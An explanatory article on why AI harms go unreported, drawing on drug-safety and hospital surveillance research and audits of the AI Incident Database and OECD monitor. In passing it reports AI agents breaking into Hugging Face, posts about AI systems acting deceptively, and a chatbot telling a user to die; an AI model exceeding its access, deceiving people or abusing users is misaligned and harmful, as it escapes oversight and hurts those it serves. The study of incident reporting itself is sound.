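# Underreporting and Silent Harms in AI Incident Surveillance

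## How harms from AI come to be recorded, or not

AI incident surveillance is the collection and study of reports about harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems already in use. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm, or nearly did. Aviation and medicine have kept similar records for decades, partly to catch dangers that testing missed. The practice is new for AI, and most of what the public knows about these harms comes from people who noticed a harm, connected it with an AI system and told somebody. A silent harm is one that nobody reports.

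Some harms are far more likely to be reported than others. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives two illustrations. In the first, a chatbot in the United States produces a shocking answer, the answer goes viral and the company issues a statement. This incident will probably enter a public database. In the second, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern, so the case will probably not be entered in a public database.

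Some harms from AI can be recorded without any investigation. In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on ageing when it called him a burden on society and told him to die. CBS News interviewed Reddy and his sister, who had been sitting beside him. Its article, *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, included a screenshot and quoted Google's admission that the reply broke its policies. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, lists the case as *Incident 845*, citing two news articles and linking to the conversation itself.

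In Finland in July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a man in his thirties from a rural area who wanted to buy building materials online. When he asked why, the company first said it did not have to give reasons, then cited a score from an outside service. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* that he had no payment defaults on file, so the score was based on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. He complained to the anti-discrimination ombudsman, who investigated for more than a year, and in April 2018 a tribunal banned the practice. Other people turned down by the same scoring presumably saw only a rejection.

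### Waiting for reports and looking for cases

The Finnish case surfaced through passive surveillance, which collects reports that others choose to send or publish. Active surveillance means searching a defined population or set of records for cases, whether or not anyone reported them. The terms come from public health. In *Introduction to Public Health Surveillance*, a course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a passive system is one in which the health department waits for doctors and laboratories to send reports. Such a system is inexpensive but incomplete. In active surveillance, a department might contact every doctor in a district each Friday to ask how many influenza patients they examined.

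Public databases, developers and regulators all collect reports about AI. The public databases, chiefly the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, draw mostly on news articles. Developers have their own feedback channels and logs, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they can gather much fuller data on their own systems than any outside database holds. Regulators receive reports where the law requires companies to file them, and such laws so far cover a small part of AI use.

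Some groups actively search for harms from AI. In 2018 two non-profits asked Germans to request their credit reports from Schufa, the country's dominant credit-rating agency, and to donate copies. According to *What a report from Germany teaches us about investigating algorithms* (2019), in the Columbia Journalism Review, some 30,000 people requested a report but only about a tenth of them uploaded it. Journalists analysed roughly 2,000 of the reports. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, they found that some people had poor ratings even though Schufa held no negative information about them. The donors were volunteers, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common this was. News coverage of the finding led to *Incident 405* in the AI Incident Database, which shows that a scoring harm that is hard to notice can be recorded if someone first spends most of a year investigating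 it.

Regulators can also find problems by questioning companies directly, without waiting for a customer to complain. In its *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers' creditworthiness* (2026), Finland's financial supervisor questioned lenders about their methods and learned that some had never checked their scoring criteria against discrimination law. This finding does not show how many people, if any, were wrongly refused credit.

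### The reporting funnel

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public database as a funnel with six filters, and a harm must pass all six to be included.

*Detection* requires that the harm take a form somebody could notice. Slow harms are much easier to miss than Gemini's reply was. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, names growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional trouble as harms that rarely produce a discrete event to report.

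*Attribution* requires that someone recognise the harm as a failure of AI. A borrower who is refused a loan knows about the refusal but may not know whether a clerk, an old debt or a statistical model was responsible, and the lender may decline to explain.

At the *recording* stage, someone has to create a record and keep it. Reddy could keep a screenshot, but in lending the lender holds the records. The Finnish supervisor found that some lenders do not keep their creditworthiness documents even for the length of the loan.

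*Disclosure* means that the record reaches somebody who reports it. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered posts on the social network X about AI systems acting deceptively, notes that professional developers may have transcripts of such behavior that they can't share because of confidentiality. Companies hold records too. The Czech daily HN reported in *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published six previously undisclosed incidents in September 2026.

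*Capture*, the database's own step, requires a volunteer to submit the article or a news-sorting program to pick it up.

The last condition is *scope*, meaning that the report has to fit the collector's definition, and definitions differ. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, while the OECD monitor classes events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards and files them separately. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents and notes that the field had no agreed definition as of July 2025. Some harms fit none of these definitions well. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* states that it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers, because it rates individual incidents. Legal thresholds also exclude some events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident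 Reporting Regimes* notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The order of the stages is a simplification. Recording can come before attribution, as when a bank's computer logs a refusal long before anyone suspects the scoring model. The order does not affect the arithmetic below, because the chance of passing all six filters is the same in any order, provided that each probability is calculated only among cases that passed the previous filters.

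### Where silent harms drop out

An *unrecognised harm* is one that the affected person does not notice, or does not see as harm. Such harms go unrecorded because they are missed at the detection stage or, in some cases, at the later attribution stage, when the person notices a bad outcome but puts it down to bad luck.

An *unreported harm* is one that somebody knows about but lacks sufficient reason or means to report. It is lost at the disclosure stage, or at the recording stage if nobody thought it worth writing down.

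A *harm hidden in averages* affects only a few people, or builds slowly, and does not visibly change an overall metric. It too is missed at the detection stage, but by a company or regulator watching the total. The people affected may know that something is wrong. If an analyst later finds the pattern, it may still be out of scope for an incident database because there is no single event to enter.

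If a newspaper described a harm but no database picked it up, the harm was reported but not captured, so it is not silent in this sense.

Epidemiologists make a similar distinction. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) uses "under-ascertainment" for infected people who never see a doctor, and "underreporting" for patients who do see one but whose cases never reach the health authorities. A law requiring AI companies to report harms does not capture those the companies don't know about, just as a law requiring doctors to report cases does not capture people who never sought care.

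### The arithmetic of the funnel

Write p₁ for the probability that someone detects a harm, p₂ for the probability that someone attributes it to AI *given* that someone has detected it, and so on down to p₆. Then:

P(harm enters the database) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Each probability must be conditional on the earlier stages because the stages are not independent. A harm vivid enough for its victim to notice at once is also easier to attribute to a chatbot and more likely to interest a journalist. Multiplying six probabilities measured separately across all harms would therefore give the wrong answer.

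Mengesha and colleagues argue that the biases at the different stages compound multiplicatively, but they give no numbers for the stages. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the effect. If each of the six stages lets through 90% of the harms that reach it, the database records 0.9⁶, or 53%, of all harms. If each lets through half, the database records only 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, even though no single stage looks extreme. Making one of those stages perfect, say by a disclosure law that everyone obeyed, would raise the share only to 3.1%.

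The underreporting rate is the share of harms found by intensive search that never reached the reporting system. The multiplier, 1/(1 − underreporting rate), converts a count of reports into an estimated total. If the search found every harm, the invented funnels would have underreporting rates of 47% and 98.4%, and multipliers of about 1.9 and 64. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* applies the same rule to each level of the reporting chain, using a multiplier of 1/x, where x is the probability of passing to the next level.

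A real example of a reporting chain with measured stages has to come from outside AI. *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2016) followed cases of food poisoning through five steps, once for the ordinary passive system and once for an active programme in 27 selected hospitals.

| Step | Share passing, passive | Share passing, active |
|---|---|---|
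| Patient seeks medical care | 38.6% | 38.6% |
| Doctor takes a sample | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Laboratory cultures the sample | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| Test detects the bacterium | 48.2% | 87.5% |
| Hospital reports the case | 9.6% | 61.1% |
| Estimated infections per reported case | 414.8 | 35.8 |

The multiplier differs by a factor of nearly 12 for the same disease in the same province. All of that difference comes from the last two steps, because Huang and colleagues used the same figures for the first three steps in both columns, taking the sampling and testing shares from the active programme's hospitals. Better laboratories and diligent reporting did not detect the 61% of sick people who never went to a doctor, and only a separate household survey revealed them. Estimates of how many AI harms go unreported likewise depend on how thoroughly researchers search for those harms. Searching a developer's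 inbox of complaints would turn up many unreported harms but very few unrecognised ones.

A single multiplier for underreporting can also mislead because some harms are reported far more often than others. *Estimating Community Incidence of Salmonella, Campylobacter, and Shiga Toxin–producing Escherichia coli Infections* reports that in Australia about one in two severe illnesses reached the authorities, compared with about one in 150 mild ones. Suppose AI incident reports must pass through six stages, and 90% of vivid harms but only 50% of quiet ones get through each stage. If 100 vivid harms and 10,000 quiet ones occur, the database will hold about 53 vivid cases and 156 quiet ones. Vivid harms would then be about 1% of all harms but a quarter of recorded cases.

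A harm's chance of being recorded can be high. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. The reports come through more than ten systems, which draw on different groups of people. A bird strike is also much easier to notice than a harm from a credit score, because it happens at one moment, to a machine that professionals fly and inspect.

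### Why a count is not a rate

Even a database with a known funnel would not show by itself whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues separate three things that a raw count mixes together: how readily people observe and report harms, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. In symbols:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability of being recorded

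Exposure is the number of people, uses or decisions in which the harm could have occurred. Reports could double because any one of the three factors doubled. Passive systems seldom show which factor changed, because they usually don't record the number of people at risk (Institute of Medicine, *Safe Medical Devices for Children*, 2006).

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from the rate of harm in the case of chatbots and self-harm. They define exposure as the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and they count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimate that exposure tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, while harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share of conversations that were harmful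 therefore fell from 60% to 33%.

Over the same two years, the matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from two to twelve. Half of the twelve were safety tests or general articles, so individual cases only tripled, but that is still well above the estimated factor of 1.7. The most likely explanation for the gap is that the press and the courts had started to pay attention, which raised the probability of a case being recorded. Comparing one year with the next cancels out a reporting bias only if the bias stays constant.

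These rough estimates extend OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot, including companion apps popular with teenagers, where the share of bad answers could be quite different. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in harm and 1.5 in exposure, their model gave a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per use fell, about 10% that harm per use was not falling, and 32% that the data were inconclusive.

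## Drug-safety studies that compare reported reactions with actual ones

To measure how many harms go unreported, researchers need to count the same harms in a second way that does not depend on reports. Drug-safety researchers have done this for decades with adverse drug reactions, which are harmful and unintended responses to a medicine at normal doses. Once a medicine is on sale, regulators rely heavily on spontaneous reporting, a passive system in which clinicians, patients and companies send in the reactions they suspect.

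### Counting the same reactions twice

Researchers look for drug reactions in a defined group of patients, for instance by reading hospital records. They then check how many of those reactions reached the spontaneous reporting system.

*Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations* (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026) compares reported reactions with an estimate of actual ones in four Swiss hospitals. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, including any that put a patient in hospital, but from 2018 to 2022 the four hospitals together sent the regulator an average of 18 reports a year. Weber and colleagues took about 23,500 admissions from the second half of 2023 and used diagnosis codes to pick out those that a drug might have caused. They read 814 charts, stopping once they had confirmed 200 cases, and from these estimated roughly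 500 drug-related admissions a year.

If the figure of 500 is right, the hospitals reported at most 3.6% of such admissions, an underreporting rate of about 96%. The true share reported was probably lower, because some of the 18 reports concerned reactions that had not led to an admission. In 2021, a record year with 62 reports, the underreporting rate would have been 88%.

The definition of a reaction makes little difference to the estimate here. Of the 200 confirmed cases, 56 were acute poisonings with drugs such as sedatives and opioids. The Swiss regulator wants these reported, but a definition limited to normal doses would mostly exclude them. Without them, the yearly estimate falls to about 360 and the underreporting rate to 95%. A more serious weakness is that the search relied on codes based on the doctors' own diagnoses. If the treating doctor never connected an illness with a drug,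 the search would probably have missed it.

Researchers can also compare rates without matching individual cases. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the number of spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions per 10,000 daily doses used in an active surveillance study. This method requires less access to personal records, but it assumes that the patients in the study resemble the drug's ordinary users.

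### The median of 94%

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, searched the literature for every study that gave a numerical estimate of underreporting. They found 37 studies from 12 countries, with 43 estimates. The median underreporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 82% and 98%.

If the search finds N reactions and R of them also appear in the reporting system, the underreporting rate is u = 1 − R/N. Rearranging gives N = R/(1 − u), so the multiplier is 1/(1 − u).

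| Estimates in Hazell and Shakir's review | Underreporting rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile, all studies | 82% | 5.6 |
| Median, all studies | 94% | 16.7 |
| Upper quartile, all studies | 98% | 50 |
| General practice, all reactions (median) | 95% | 20 |
| General practice, serious reactions (median) | 80% | 5 |
| Hospitals, serious reactions (median) | 95% | 20 |
| One serious reaction to one drug (median of 19 studies) | 85% | 6.7 |

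Five of the ten general practice studies gave some evidence that doctors report serious reactions more often than mild ones, but in five of the eight hospital studies the underreporting rate for serious reactions was still 95%. Overall, Hazell and Shakir found no significant difference in underreporting between general practice and hospitals.

When underreporting is high, a small change in the rate changes the multiplier a lot. Raising the rate from 94% to 98% triples the estimated number of reactions. The multipliers for the middle half of the estimates span a factor of nine. Averaging the rates also gives a different result from averaging the multipliers. For three studies with rates of 82%, 94% and 98%, the average rate is 91%, which gives a multiplier of 11.5, but the average of their three multipliers is 24.

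The review's median describes a collection of studies that used a wide variety of methods to look for different reactions, so it isn't a constant that holds for every drug. The rate also excludes reactions that the intensive search missed. The multiplier would still be correct if doctors reported those at the same rate as the others, but reactions that are hard to find in a chart are probably also hard for a doctor to recognise. If a search found only half of all reactions and nobody reported any of the rest, the real multiplier at a 94% underreporting rate would be 33, twice the calculated one.

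The figures are also old. Hazell and Shakir asked for research on whether internet forms and direct reporting by patients would reduce underreporting. Yet recent papers still rely on estimates from that period. For example, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* calls the extent of underreporting unknown and cites a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of reactions are reported. The Swiss result suggests that underreporting rates above 90% still occur, at least in some hospitals.

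The share of reactions that get reported varies widely between studies. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years had been reported to the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, staff had submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions.

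In *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug‐induced' disorders*, Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006) compared British reports of 20 types of reaction with hospital statistics. The number of reports ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital cases. A ratio above 100% means the hospital statistics, supposedly the fuller count, contained fewer cases than the reporting system. Either the hospitals had missed some cases or the two sources had classified them differently.

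### Why doctors and patients do not report

In 1976 the British physician William Inman listed reasons why doctors fail to report adverse reactions. His list became known as the "seven deadly sins", and other researchers later extended it. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) used the extended list to sort the findings of 65 studies from 36 countries.

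| Reason | What it covers | Studies naming it, of 65 | Average share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Failing to recognise the reaction, not knowing how to report, or thinking that only serious reactions count | 56 | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, putting it off | 55 | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that medicines on sale are safe and their serious reactions already known | 30 | 28.6% |
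| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 29 | 26.9% |
| Insecurity | Thinking it nearly impossible to tell whether the drug was the cause | 22 | 34.4% |
| No form available | The form is not there when needed | 22 | 37.4% |
| Legal worries | Fear of a lawsuit | 19 | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 18 | 23.5% |

García-Abeijon and colleagues found that 86% of studies identified ignorance as a reason for underreporting. In those studies, a little over a third of respondents cited it, on average. Age, sex and profession made little difference to underreporting.

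These results come almost entirely from surveys, and none of the 65 studies described the non-respondents. Clinicians who ignore reporting forms may well ignore questionnaires too. Surveys are also more useful for learning why doctors did not report reactions they suspected (unreported harms) than for finding reactions they attributed to something else (unrecognised harms).

García-Abeijon and colleagues found that the reasons for underreporting had changed little since their previous review in 2009, although some of these obstacles look easy to remove. Workshops and lectures increased reporting, but the effect faded.

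Patients could in principle fill some of the gap, and since 2012 European law has let them report directly to the authorities, but many do not know that they can. *Factors affecting patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Al Dweik, Stacey and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 21 studies, seven of which measured awareness. In those seven, about 75% of participants did not know of any reporting system, with the share ranging from 44% to 94% across studies. Other patients were unsure whose job it was to report, or saw no point once the reaction had passed. In Uganda and Nepal, some could not afford the postage. Those who did report mostly wanted to spare others the same experience.

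Costa, Abeijon and colleagues (2023), in *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients*, found only 13 studies on the question. Ignorance was again the most common factor, appearing in ten of them. Three studies found that people with more education were more likely to report, and one study each found the same for people with higher incomes and people living in towns. Opening a system to the public brings in more reports, but may therefore skew them towards harms to people who are already well served.

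### Staff reports and patient charts in hospitals

Hospitals run their own passive systems, in which staff file a report when medical care harms a patient. The harms include infections, falls and surgical injuries as well as drug reactions. The patient's chart provides a second source for checking the reports.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, compared three methods of detecting adverse events in the same 795 patients at three large American hospitals. One method, the Global Trigger Tool, is a procedure for reviewing patient charts. Trained reviewers, usually nurses and pharmacists, look for triggers such as an abnormal laboratory result, an order to stop a medicine or the use of an antidote. When they find one, they investigate whether the patient was harmed, and a doctor checks their conclusion.

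The three methods together found 393 adverse events. Chart review found 354 of them, an automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems contained four. Eight of the events ended in death, and staff had reported none of these. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety is unlikely to explain the low reporting.

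The counts for the three methods add up to exactly 393, which implies that no two methods found the same event. If so, chart review missed the four events that staff reported, so it was also incomplete. Classen and colleagues had a stake in the result, because all were affiliated with the institute that developed the tool and partly funded the study.

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had no such stake and reached a less extreme figure. For its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), it randomly sampled 780 hospital patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Doctors reading their records identified 302 harmful events. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event. Of the 293 events the hospitals answered about, staff had reported 40 (14%), although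 every hospital had a reporting system.

When the inspectors asked why the other events were missing, hospital administrators said that staff had not seen 62% of all events as reportable, often because there had been no obvious error or because staff regarded the harm as an expected side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. If staff had reported all of those, the hospitals would have captured 38% of events. Reminders and more time for paperwork would therefore have left most of the harm unrecorded.

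Whether staff reported an event had more to do with its type than its severity. They reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. They reported two of the 18 events that caused death or permanent disability. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which happen at a single moment, whereas infections develop over days and are common on the wards. Some administrators worried that this reporting pattern would draw money towards preventing falls and away from preventing complications such as blood clots.

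An update, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), reported that hospitals had failed to capture 49% of harmful events, down from 86%. For a further 16% of events, the inspectors could not tell whether the hospital had captured them. HHS OIG read the drop as a sign of improvement, but the new figure covers other surveillance systems as well as incident reports. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had most often found the events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time patient monitoring (40%). Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from active searching.

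Even when hospitals recorded a harm event, they rarely reported it externally. According to *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required outside reports for 15 of the 94 events that hospitals had recorded, and hospitals had sent reports for five.

### What a few reports can reveal

Regulators have good reason to keep spontaneous reporting despite these gaps, because discovering a rare, distinctive harm takes far fewer cases than measuring it.

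Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took around 1960, often for morning sickness. Thousands of their babies were born with missing or severely shortened limbs. Such malformations were otherwise so rare that a doctor who saw several in a short time had reason to look for a common cause. In 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia independently traced them to the drug. The disaster led many countries to create their first modern systems for reporting drug reactions.

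Low reporting rates need not prevent regulators from discovering that a medicine causes a rare condition. Suppose 100,000 people take a medicine that gives one in 2,000 of them a condition that normally affects one person in a million. The medicine causes 50 cases, and if doctors report 6% of them, the regulator receives three reports. If the medicine had no effect, the regulator would expect 0.1 cases among these patients and 0.006 reports. Three reports would therefore be very hard to explain as coincidence.

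The history of drug withdrawals supports this defence. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, identified the best evidence available before each medicine was first withdrawn. For 330 of the 462 medicines (71%, though the abstract gives 72%), that evidence consisted of case reports. Regulators and companies therefore often acted without a formal study showing how common the reaction was.

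But a list of withdrawn medicines includes only those whose dangers somebody noticed. A medicine whose harm looked like ordinary illness could stay on sale, so the 72% does not measure the share of dangerous medicines that case reports would catch. The role of case reports has also shrunk. They were the best evidence for 85% of the withdrawn medicines launched in the 1950s, 64% of those launched in the 1990s and 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, although the last group has only 26 products.

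Reports also did not always lead to quick action. The median interval between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three years for medicines launched after 1960.

### Rofecoxib and the common heart attack

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. European and American regulators approved it in 1999, and its manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke.

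A doctor had little chance of noticing this. Suppose that 1% of arthritis patients have a heart attack each year, and that a painkiller raises this to 1.5%. Among 100,000 users, the drug would cause 500 extra heart attacks a year, ten times as many cases as in the earlier example of a rare condition. Yet a doctor with 20 such patients would see one heart attack about every three years instead of one every five. Each heart attack would also have other plausible causes, such as age, smoking or the arthritis itself.

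Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reconstructed what health records and spontaneous reports would have shown at the time. They used health records covering about 30 million people in four European countries to compare heart attack rates during rofecoxib use with rates at other times. The spontaneous reports came from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's collection.

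In the health records, the heart attack rate in the third quarter of 2000 was 4.5 times as high during rofecoxib use as without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 6.7. This was above the threshold of 2 that Patadia and colleagues used to define a warning signal. VigiBase did not receive a report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause until the end of 2003. The reports crossed the separate statistical threshold used for them in the last quarter of 2004, just after the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug.

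That four-year difference is probably the most time that using the records could have saved. Patadia and colleagues knew which drug and which illness to look for, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had to screen many combinations. Delays in obtaining the data could have added six months to a year. They also did not correct for confounding, so some of the early excess may have occurred because people prescribed rofecoxib already had a higher risk of heart attack. The estimate later settled at around 2.

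The delay also had causes other than missing reports. A clinical trial submitted to the US regulator in June 2000 had already found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, an older painkiller (0.5% of patients versus 0.1%). Experts at first thought the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Another trial, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo, eventually led to the drug's withdrawal.

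By the end of 2010, VigiBase held 2,422 reports of heart attacks on rofecoxib. In 93% of them, the heart attack happened before the drug was withdrawn but was reported afterwards. Late reports would be expected to describe earlier heart attacks, since patients had stopped taking the drug, but it is striking how few people had reported them while patients were still at risk. Patadia and colleagues suggest that official confirmation made doctors more willing to report, and that lawsuits in North America may have prompted others to come forward, but they did not test either explanation.

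### When missing reports cancel out

If doctors report 6% of the reactions to each of two medicines, the reports can still be used to compare them, because a medicine that causes twice as many reactions per patient will produce twice as many reports per patient. The comparison is unreliable if doctors are more alert to one of the medicines, for instance because it is new.

Analysts often use a measure that tolerates more unevenness and does not require knowing how many people took each medicine. The *reporting odds ratio* uses four counts of reports:

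- a: the medicine of interest with the reaction of interest
- b: the medicine of interest with any other reaction
- c: all other medicines with the reaction of interest
- d: all other medicines with any other reaction

The ratio is (a/b)/(c/d), or ad/bc. A value of 2 means that the odds of a report being about this reaction rather than another are twice as high for this medicine as for other medicines. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a recent study of a cancer treatment, counted a result as a signal if there were at least three reports and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval was above 1.

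Now let p with the matching letter stand for the share of actual events that people report in each of the four groups. Then:

reported ratio = actual ratio × (pₐ × p_d)/(p_b × p_c)

If all four shares are equal, the correction is 1 and underreporting does not affect the expected ratio. The correction is also 1 if doctors report all reactions to a new medicine more readily, because pₐ and p_b rise by the same factor. The same holds if they underreport heart attacks equally for every medicine, because pₐ and p_c fall by the same factor. The ratio is distorted when people report one particular combination of medicine and reaction more or less readily than the rest.

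In the invented example below, heart attacks are truly twice as prominent among events on medicine X as among events on other medicines.

| | a: X, heart attack | b: X, other | c: Others, heart attack | d: Others, other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual events | 200 | 900 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2 |
| People report 6% of everything | 12 | 54 | 60 | 540 | 2 |
| People report only 3% of heart attacks on X | 6 | 54 | 60 | 540 | 1 |
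| After publicity, people report 60% of heart attacks on X | 120 | 54 | 60 | 540 | 20 |

Even uniform underreporting makes the estimate less precise. With all events counted, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 2 would run from 1.7 to 2.4. With 6% of them counted, it runs from 1.0 to 3.9, and the signal barely passes the test. In the third row, doctors are half as likely to suspect medicine X as to suspect other medicines, so a real danger disappears from the data. In the last row, publicity makes the same danger look ten times larger than it is.

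Pharmacologists call a rise in reports after publicity the *notoriety effect*. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after warnings in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. Such a rise may occur only because doctors have learned what to look for.

Publicity about one medicine can also distort the figures for others. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* describes a *spillover effect*, in which reports also rise for similar medicines, and a *masking effect*, in which reports about one medicine hide a problem with another. Masking follows from the formula. Suppose a second medicine, Z, has 12 reports of heart attacks and 54 of other reactions, the same as X had when reporting was uniform. Z is compared with X and the other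 medicines in the table. Its ratio is 1.8 before the publicity about X and falls to 0.7 once X has 120 reports of heart attacks, although nothing about Z has changed.

Analysts could correct for these effects if they knew how much each had changed the reporting shares, but they usually lack that information. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which examined 20,854 German reports from two decades, concluded that it was impossible to work out how much each effect had contributed to the number of reports.

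## Audits of AI incident databases and searches beyond them

Most people harmed by AI have no form for reporting it and no regulator to send one to, unlike doctors who suspect a drug reaction. A harm usually has to become news before it can enter either of the main public collections, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

### How the two collections work

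Anyone can send the AIID a news article, court filing or social media post through a web form. Human editors decide whether each submission describes an incident and group submissions about the same incident. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by the time of their study, 4,932 from 123 named contributors and the rest from an unknown number of anonymous contributors.

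Fewer people shape the database than its 123 named contributors suggest. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the 962 incidents it held in March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent a single report, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active were current or former editors. If most of the 123 named contributors also sent only one item each, at most 61 people supplied nearly 99% of the named submissions.

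Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Their interests can affect what the database contains. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and warned that this focus might reflect sampling bias because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. The number of articles filed under an incident, which ranges from 1 to 58, is a poor guide to press interest because it also depends on submitters' choices. One prolific submitter described stopping the search for more articles when new ones added nothing interesting or time ran out.

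OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the monitor's process, which has been in use since November 2024 and is mostly automated. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

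To avoid duplicates, the software compares a summary of each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and uses a language model to determine whether they belong together. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably appear as a separate event. The OECD does not verify the news stories and acknowledges that they probably cover only a subset of AI incidents.

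When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives later totals of more than 1,600 for the AIID and more than 17,000 for the OECD monitor, though the OECD total probably includes hazards. The tenfold difference comes at least partly from how the two collections gather and group articles, so the OECD monitor does not necessarily cover ten times as much harm.

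### What news coverage leaves out

Richards and colleagues conclude that the AIID is an incomplete and unrepresentative record of harm from AI. Journalists favour surprising or controversial events and pay more attention to some victims than to others. They are unlikely to cover a type of harm that nobody has yet investigated or described clearly. Contributors submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that do reach the press, almost always from articles in English.

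Large technology companies built or ran the AI system in 35% of the 962 incidents. Tesla crashes made up 41 entries. Another 44 were about scams, and nearly all of these used deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Such harms involve a recognisable product, a famous person or a wrecked car.

The companies involved could supply some of the information that journalists miss. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a system's developer or operator. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports, which covered 48 incidents, and found only five proactive statements from the organisations responsible, and these revealed little about what had gone wrong. Most of the other reports recorded reactions from victims, campaigners or politicians, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist.

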